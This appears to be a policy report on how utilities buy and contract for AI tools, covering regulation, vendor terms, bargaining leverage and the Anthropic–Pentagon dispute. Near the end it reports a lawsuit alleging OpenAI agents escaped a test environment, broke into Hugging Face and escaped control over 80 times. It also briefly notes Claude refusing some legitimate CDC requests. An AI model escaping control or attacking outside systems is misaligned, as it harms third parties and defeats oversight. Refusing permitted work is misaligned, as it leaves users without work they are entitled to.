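Products already on the market are also exempt from the high-risk rules until the vendor significantly changes their design. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendments clarified that placing one copy on the market in time also exempts later copies of the same product. A vendor that sells its first pipeline monitor in November 2027 could therefore sell 500 more in 2028 without meeting the new requirements, provided the design stayed the same. This gives the vendor a reason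 to leave the design unchanged or to describe each improvement as minor.

Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* lists duties that already apply to network operators, including bans on certain AI practices, measures to improve employees' understanding of AI, and the NIS2 security rules. Most of these duties concern how the operator behaves, so they add little to what a utility can demand from its vendor.

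### Bills in Congress

No US federal law imposes comparable duties on AI developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals as of December 4, 2026, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

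A utility could not tell from a general model's approval whether the model is suitable for a control room. An evaluator might confirm that the model won't help someone build a weapon but never test it on questions about electrical transformers. Many utility tools, such as ERCOT's battery forecasts, would probably be too small to need approval. A slow approval process could still help utilities, because developers might replace their models less often.

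Liability could change a developer's behaviour more. In the earlier example of a $100 million failure, a $2 million liability cap meant that $1 million of tests saved the vendor only $60,000. If a law made the vendor responsible for another $40 million in losses to third parties, the same tests would save it $1.26 million, so it would have a reason to run them without being paid extra. But it is unclear whether the SAFE AI Act would work this way for utilities. Breaking into another company's network is clearly an act against a third party, but producing a forecast that is 1,000 megawatts too low may not be, even if thousands of homes lose power.

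Some state laws already bind developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It focuses on catastrophes such as weapons attacks and models that escape control, so it would not normally cover bad advice to a grid operator. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

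### Official advice and ISO/IEC 42001

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to:

- learn the particular risks of AI and train their staff in them
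- use AI only where the benefit justifies the added risk
- set up governance and keep testing the system
- keep people in charge and have a safe way to continue if the AI fails

The principles are more specific than most AI guidance. They warn against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology. They also encourage operators to ask suppliers where a product contains AI, but no rule requires suppliers to answer.

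NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and is working on guidance for critical infrastructure. The framework divides the work into governing AI, mapping where and how an organisation uses it, measuring the risks and managing them. It sets no thresholds, such as a maximum error rate for a forecast, so two utilities could follow it and accept very different products. New York's commission may have to decide how much error to allow before it can use such a framework to judge adequacy.

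Idaho National Laboratory has produced more practical help for grid operators in its *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026). The workbook begins with a commercial warning that 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments. The figure comes from many sectors, so it may not hold for utilities. The warning still matters for safety, because a utility that decides not to buy a useless product also avoids its risks.

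A vendor may offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The auditor checks whether the organisation has assigned responsibility for its AI, assesses its risks and effects, and follows its own procedures. The vendor chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a utility first has to check that the product it wants is included.

Even then, the certificate doesn't show how accurate a particular model is, how it behaves in rare weather or how often it guesses. A vendor could use the same certificate to sell one model that catches 99% of dangerous pressure rises and another that catches 80%. Certificates of this kind usually last three years, with a smaller audit each year. A vendor that updates its model every three months would release 12 versions in that time, and the auditor wouldn't have to test any of them.

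An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is better evidence of whether the vendor will notice and handle a problem. A company with a working complaints procedure is more likely to investigate when a utility reports a strange forecast. In this respect, the certificate resembles those that makers of control products obtain for their development processes. ISO/IEC 42001 is different from the European quality management standard published in October 2026, so being certified to it doesn't create a presumption that a vendor complies with the AI Act.

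### AI companies as users of the grid

American regulators have moved faster on the electricity that AI companies use. A large data centre counts as a user of the high-voltage grid, so section 215 can apply to it. In July 2026 FERC directed NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other computational loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC and the grid operator PJM each sent FERC proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC had taken about 14 months after FERC's order to submit its supply-chain standard. The data-centre proposals still need FERC's approval, however, so it is too early to compare when the rules take effect.

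Many data centres can disconnect from the grid at once. In July 2024, a faulty power line in northern Virginia caused six voltage dips within about 80 seconds. The backup systems at many data centres counted the dips and switched to their own power after the third. This removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once, and grid operators had to reduce generation to match. No equipment at the data centres had failed. Each backup system protected its owner as designed, but switching so many data centres together created a problem for everyone else on the grid.

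Google, for example, runs large data centres and also supplies a weather model to utilities. A federal reliability standard could soon apply to the company if one of its data centres suddenly stopped drawing 500 megawatts. But if its weather model led a utility to underestimate demand by the same amount, only the utility would be responsible under section 215.

The difference exists because a data centre can disturb the grid within seconds, before anyone can intervene, whereas a utility can check or reject a forecast before acting on it. This reason is weaker for an AI adviser that operators have learned to trust, and it hardly applies to AI that operates the equipment itself.

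## Bargaining power between utilities and AI vendors in 2026

An American utility that wants its AI vendor to report incidents or keep an old model available has to get those promises into a contract. The large AI companies' standard contracts contain few such promises. Whether a utility can negotiate more depends on how much the vendor wants its business and how easily the utility could do without the vendor.

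### What the standard terms promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as published in November 2026, limit the company's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI set the same limit in its services agreement of May 2025. A newer OpenAI agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, but the OpenAI column below describes the 2025 agreement.

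| What a utility needs | Anthropic (November 2026) | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for a failure | At most 12 months' fees, and nothing for indirect losses | The same limits, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Accurate answers | No warranty | The service will match its documentation, but its answers may be wrong |
| Notice of model changes | No clause | Only if an update "materially reduces" functionality |
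| Incident reports | No clause in the main terms | No clause in the main terms |
| Audit rights | No right to inspect, but security audit reports are available | A copy of the latest security audit report, once a year |
| Continued service | Anthropic can end the contract on 30 days' notice | The contract runs for an agreed term unless one side breaches it |

Suppose a utility pays $600,000 a year for an AI forecast, and one bad forecast forces it to buy $15 million of emergency power. Under the liability cap, it could recover at most $600,000, and it might recover nothing because the vendor would probably call the emergency power an indirect loss. With a cap that low, the $1 million test campaign in the earlier example would save the vendor only $18,000.

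After OpenAI notifies a customer that an update has reduced functionality, the customer has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. ConductAtlas found the same deadline in a copy of the terms from August 2026. A utility that runs the old and new models side by side for three weeks would miss that deadline. It might not get a notice at all if the only change was that warnings reached operators later, since the service would still have all its functions. OpenAI can change previews at any time without notice.

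Anthropic can suspend the service if it reasonably believes the service is under attack, or if providing it would become materially more expensive, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. A utility could therefore lose its AI adviser during a cyberattack, when its operators might want it most.

Vendors also restrict how customers use their models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions about critical infrastructure without human review. A utility that let an OpenAI model operate circuit breakers without such review would probably have breached them. The restriction protects the public as well as the vendor, but after an accident such a utility would also be in breach of contract.

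Larger customers can negotiate different terms, though few of the results become public.

### Small orders and little time

A utility that pays $2 million a year to an AI company with $20 billion in annual sales provides 0.01% of the company's revenue. If the utility wants to keep using a model that the company plans to retire, and running that model costs $3 million a year, the company would rather lose the order. A specialist firm with $40 million in sales would try much harder to keep the same customer, but it may be renting its model from the large company and have no say in when the model retires.

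Few companies sell the most capable models. This matters more for AI that runs grid studies than for a demand forecast, which needs good weather data more than a model that can write software. In the Oak Ridge tests, OpenAI's model wrote fully traceable reports far more often than Google's, so a utility that needs such reports couldn't convincingly threaten to leave OpenAI for that Google model.

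Long negotiations also cost utilities money. Santee Cooper hopes to save up to $3 million a year with Google's tools, so three months of arguing about liability could cost it up to $750,000 in lost savings. Shareholders of a private utility have a further reason to hurry, because the company keeps any savings until its next rate case.

### Where a utility can find leverage

Thirty utilities could split the $3 million cost of keeping an old model running, paying $100,000 each. They could also make the same demands of every vendor, much as the British buyers' clubs did with makers of control systems. A common specification could require vendors to give six months' notice before retiring a model and to offer the old and new versions side by side for a period.

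Antitrust law limits what a group of utilities can agree to. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it applies to buyers as well as sellers. Utilities can usually publish a shared specification that each member is free to ignore. An agreement to boycott a vendor, or to pay no more than a certain price, carries much more legal risk, even if its purpose is safety.

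Members of the group may also have conflicting interests. NextEra, which sells AI tools to other utilities, could gain from a specification that its product already meets. If all 30 utilities settled on one model, a single flaw could also affect them all.

A utility could instead buy from a control-system maker that builds a model into its product and accepts liability for the whole product. The maker knows how utilities work and may hope to keep the customer for 25 years. But it has to buy the model from an AI company, possibly on standard terms that cap the AI company's liability at one year's fees. Suppose the maker accepts $20 million of liability to each of ten utilities and pays the AI company $3 million a year. If one model update causes failures at all ten, the maker could owe $200 million and recover at most $3 million.

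A maker that accepts liability for its model's advice will probably charge for the risk, set a low cap on what it owes, or keep the model away from important decisions. The last would help safety. Anthropic requires customers to warn their own users not to rely on the model's factual statements without checking them independently. A maker would struggle to require that warning and also guarantee the advice. After an accident, a maker that had accepted liability would have a financial reason to blame the operator, and it might control most of the evidence.

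No vendor can suspend, change or withdraw an open-weight model that a utility runs on its own servers. A private utility can probably add the servers to its rate base, which it usually can't do with a subscription. But open licences generally disclaim all liability, so the utility gives up even a claim for 12 months' fees. Some leading open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, come from China, and the August executive order on foreign-produced grid equipment and software might restrict them.

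A utility can use an open-weight model as leverage in negotiations without deploying it. Suppose a hosted model would save $5 million a year after fees, and an open-weight model would save $4 million after running costs. The utility should then refuse the hosted model if its contract would leave the utility with over $1 million a year more in expected losses than the open-weight model would. Its threat to refuse is credible only if it has tested the open-weight model and has people who can run it.

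A utility can also decide not to buy at all. Southwest Power Pool, for example, planned to keep its conventional grid studies, so it could drop its AI tool if the results or the terms were bad. Walking away gets harder as staff lose practice in the old method, and the option doesn't help much when a vendor adds AI to a control product the utility already owns. If a utility does refuse, a state commission might ask why customers missed out on the savings, so the utility should keep a record of what it asked for and what the vendor refused.

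Cloud companies depend on utilities to power their data centres. When Google sells its weather model, it might listen more closely to a utility that is about to connect one of its 500-megawatt data centres than to other customers. But utilities generally have to serve customers on published terms without undue discrimination, so a utility can't offer a faster connection in return for a better AI contract. Other companies waiting to connect could complain to the regulator, and using a monopoly this way might also break antitrust law.

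The utility has its own financial reason not to upset a future data-centre customer. If it spends $500 million on lines and substations for the data centre and raises half from shareholders, those shareholders earn about $24.6 million in the first year at the average authorized return. The utility is unlikely to risk those earnings over a $2 million software contract. The data-centre customer may also have no control over the AI model's terms, since AI laboratories rent much of their computing from cloud companies.

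### Changing vendors and changing versions

A utility that adopts an AI adviser gradually becomes dependent on it. Staff convert manuals and outage records into a format the product can search, and engineers connect it to other software. Operators learn how to phrase questions and which answers to distrust. The utility also collects test results on the model's behavior, which are of little use for evaluating a different one.

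The costs below are invented, but they show why the best time to change vendors is when a model retires.

| Task | Move to another vendor's model | Move to the same vendor's new version |
|---|---|---|
| Convert documents and data | $200,000 | $0 |
| Rebuild connections to other software | $600,000 | $50,000 |
| Retrain operators | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Test the model and run it alongside the old one | $500,000 | $500,000 |
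| Total | $1.5 million | $600,000 |

While the old version remains available, staying with the vendor costs the utility nothing extra, and leaving costs $1.5 million. Once the vendor retires that version, the utility has to repeat the tests whether it stays or leaves. Staying then costs $600,000, and leaving costs only $900,000 more. Each forced retirement therefore weakens the vendor's bargaining position, provided the utility has time to hold a tender. Anthropic's six months' notice for Claude 3 Opus would leave little time for a utility that needs approval from several departments.

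A utility that relies on one vendor and always takes the latest version risks changes in price, terms and behaviour, and each update makes its test results outdated. A utility that stays on one version knows the product better each year, but attackers may too, and the model falls behind newer ones. With open-weight models, a utility can keep using the same version without depending on a vendor.

Frequent updates are the more expensive problem. If a vendor replaced its model every 22 months, a utility would spend $4 million at the prices above to fully test eight replacements over 15 years. If the model changed every three months, full tests would cost about $30 million over the same period. Few utilities would pay that, so most would test less and accept a smaller safety margin. The right to stay on each version until the vendor retires it could therefore be worth more to a utility than a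 modest discount.

A vendor's contract can make it harder for a utility to build a replacement. Anthropic forbids customers from using its services to train competing models, and OpenAI had a similar rule in its 2025 agreement. A utility that trained its own model on a vendor's answers might breach such a term, although it is unclear whether a private tool for one control room would count as competing. The utility can safely keep its own test questions and the answers its operators agreed on, which it needs to compare vendors.

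### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how far a vendor and a very large buyer may go in a disagreement over usage restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the negotiations. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to remove all its restrictions on a new deployment of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

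On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, the department would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide the service without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

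Two courts have since ruled on designations under different laws. On August 27 the California court found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a fair process and misused the procurement law it relied on. The court also said the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

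On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Writing on November 20, Morse expected the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

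Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is good evidence that a vendor can turn down a $200 million customer, but weaker evidence that it would refuse a utility. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up restrictions that the company considered essential to its purpose. A utility mostly wants the vendor to take on extra duties, such as incident reports, which the vendor can price. Some of a vendor's restrictions may also be useful to a utility. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and a gas company would want a similar warning if a model were not reliable enough to control its valves.

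A utility can refuse to buy from a vendor, but it can't designate the vendor a security risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the Pentagon should have refused to buy. A city-owned utility such as LADWP is a public body, so the constitutional limits on punishing a vendor for its public statements may apply to it too.

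A dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic could hurt utilities that have no part in it. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic argued in a statement quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) that one of the designations could not affect contractors' work for other customers. But a control-system maker with both military and utility customers might remove Claude from all its products rather than maintain two versions. The Pentagon gave itself at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and a utility might have no longer than that to test a replacement.

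The court record also shows that a large buyer can get an isolated version of a model. The department used a special version called Claude Gov, and Anthropic could not see how the department used it or intervene technically. A group of utilities might ask for a similar installation, which would suit a control room better than the ordinary online service. In 2025 the ordinary version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A utility's security staff might have the same problem when they ask how an attacker could open a circuit breaker.

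### Liability outside the contract

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it, and California had not agreed to one when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. California still has to prove these allegations.

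The state wants a court order as well as civil penalties. An order could change how OpenAI tests its models, which a single utility could hardly achieve through a contract. The penalties would not reimburse a utility for its losses.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But it allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, a utility with no subpoena power and no incident-reporting clause in its contract should expect to learn even less.

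A blackout that followed bad AI advice to a grid operator would be a harder legal case than a break-in. Hugging Face had not asked OpenAI's agents to do anything on its computers, whereas a utility chooses its AI adviser, accepts the vendor's terms and decides how operators use it. A court would therefore have to consider whether the utility's own decisions caused the blackout.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The suit includes two counts of negligence and two of product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. If courts treat an AI model as a product, people injured by a defective model may be able to claim damages from its maker even if they have no contract with the company. That would give vendors a reason to test more carefully, even if every utility accepted a low cap on vendor liability.

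It would help the utility itself much less. American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses, such as the cost of emergency power, in negligence and product liability cases. Anthropic's liability cap also applies to both kinds of claim as far as the law allows. California law, which governs its contracts with American customers, generally doesn't let a company contract out of liability for fraud or wilful injury, but a bad forecast would rarely involve either.

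Many utilities also limit what they owe their customers for a power cut. A shop that lost $20,000 of frozen food might get nothing from the utility and sue the AI vendor instead. It would then have to prove that the model's advice caused the power cut, using records that the utility and the vendor control.
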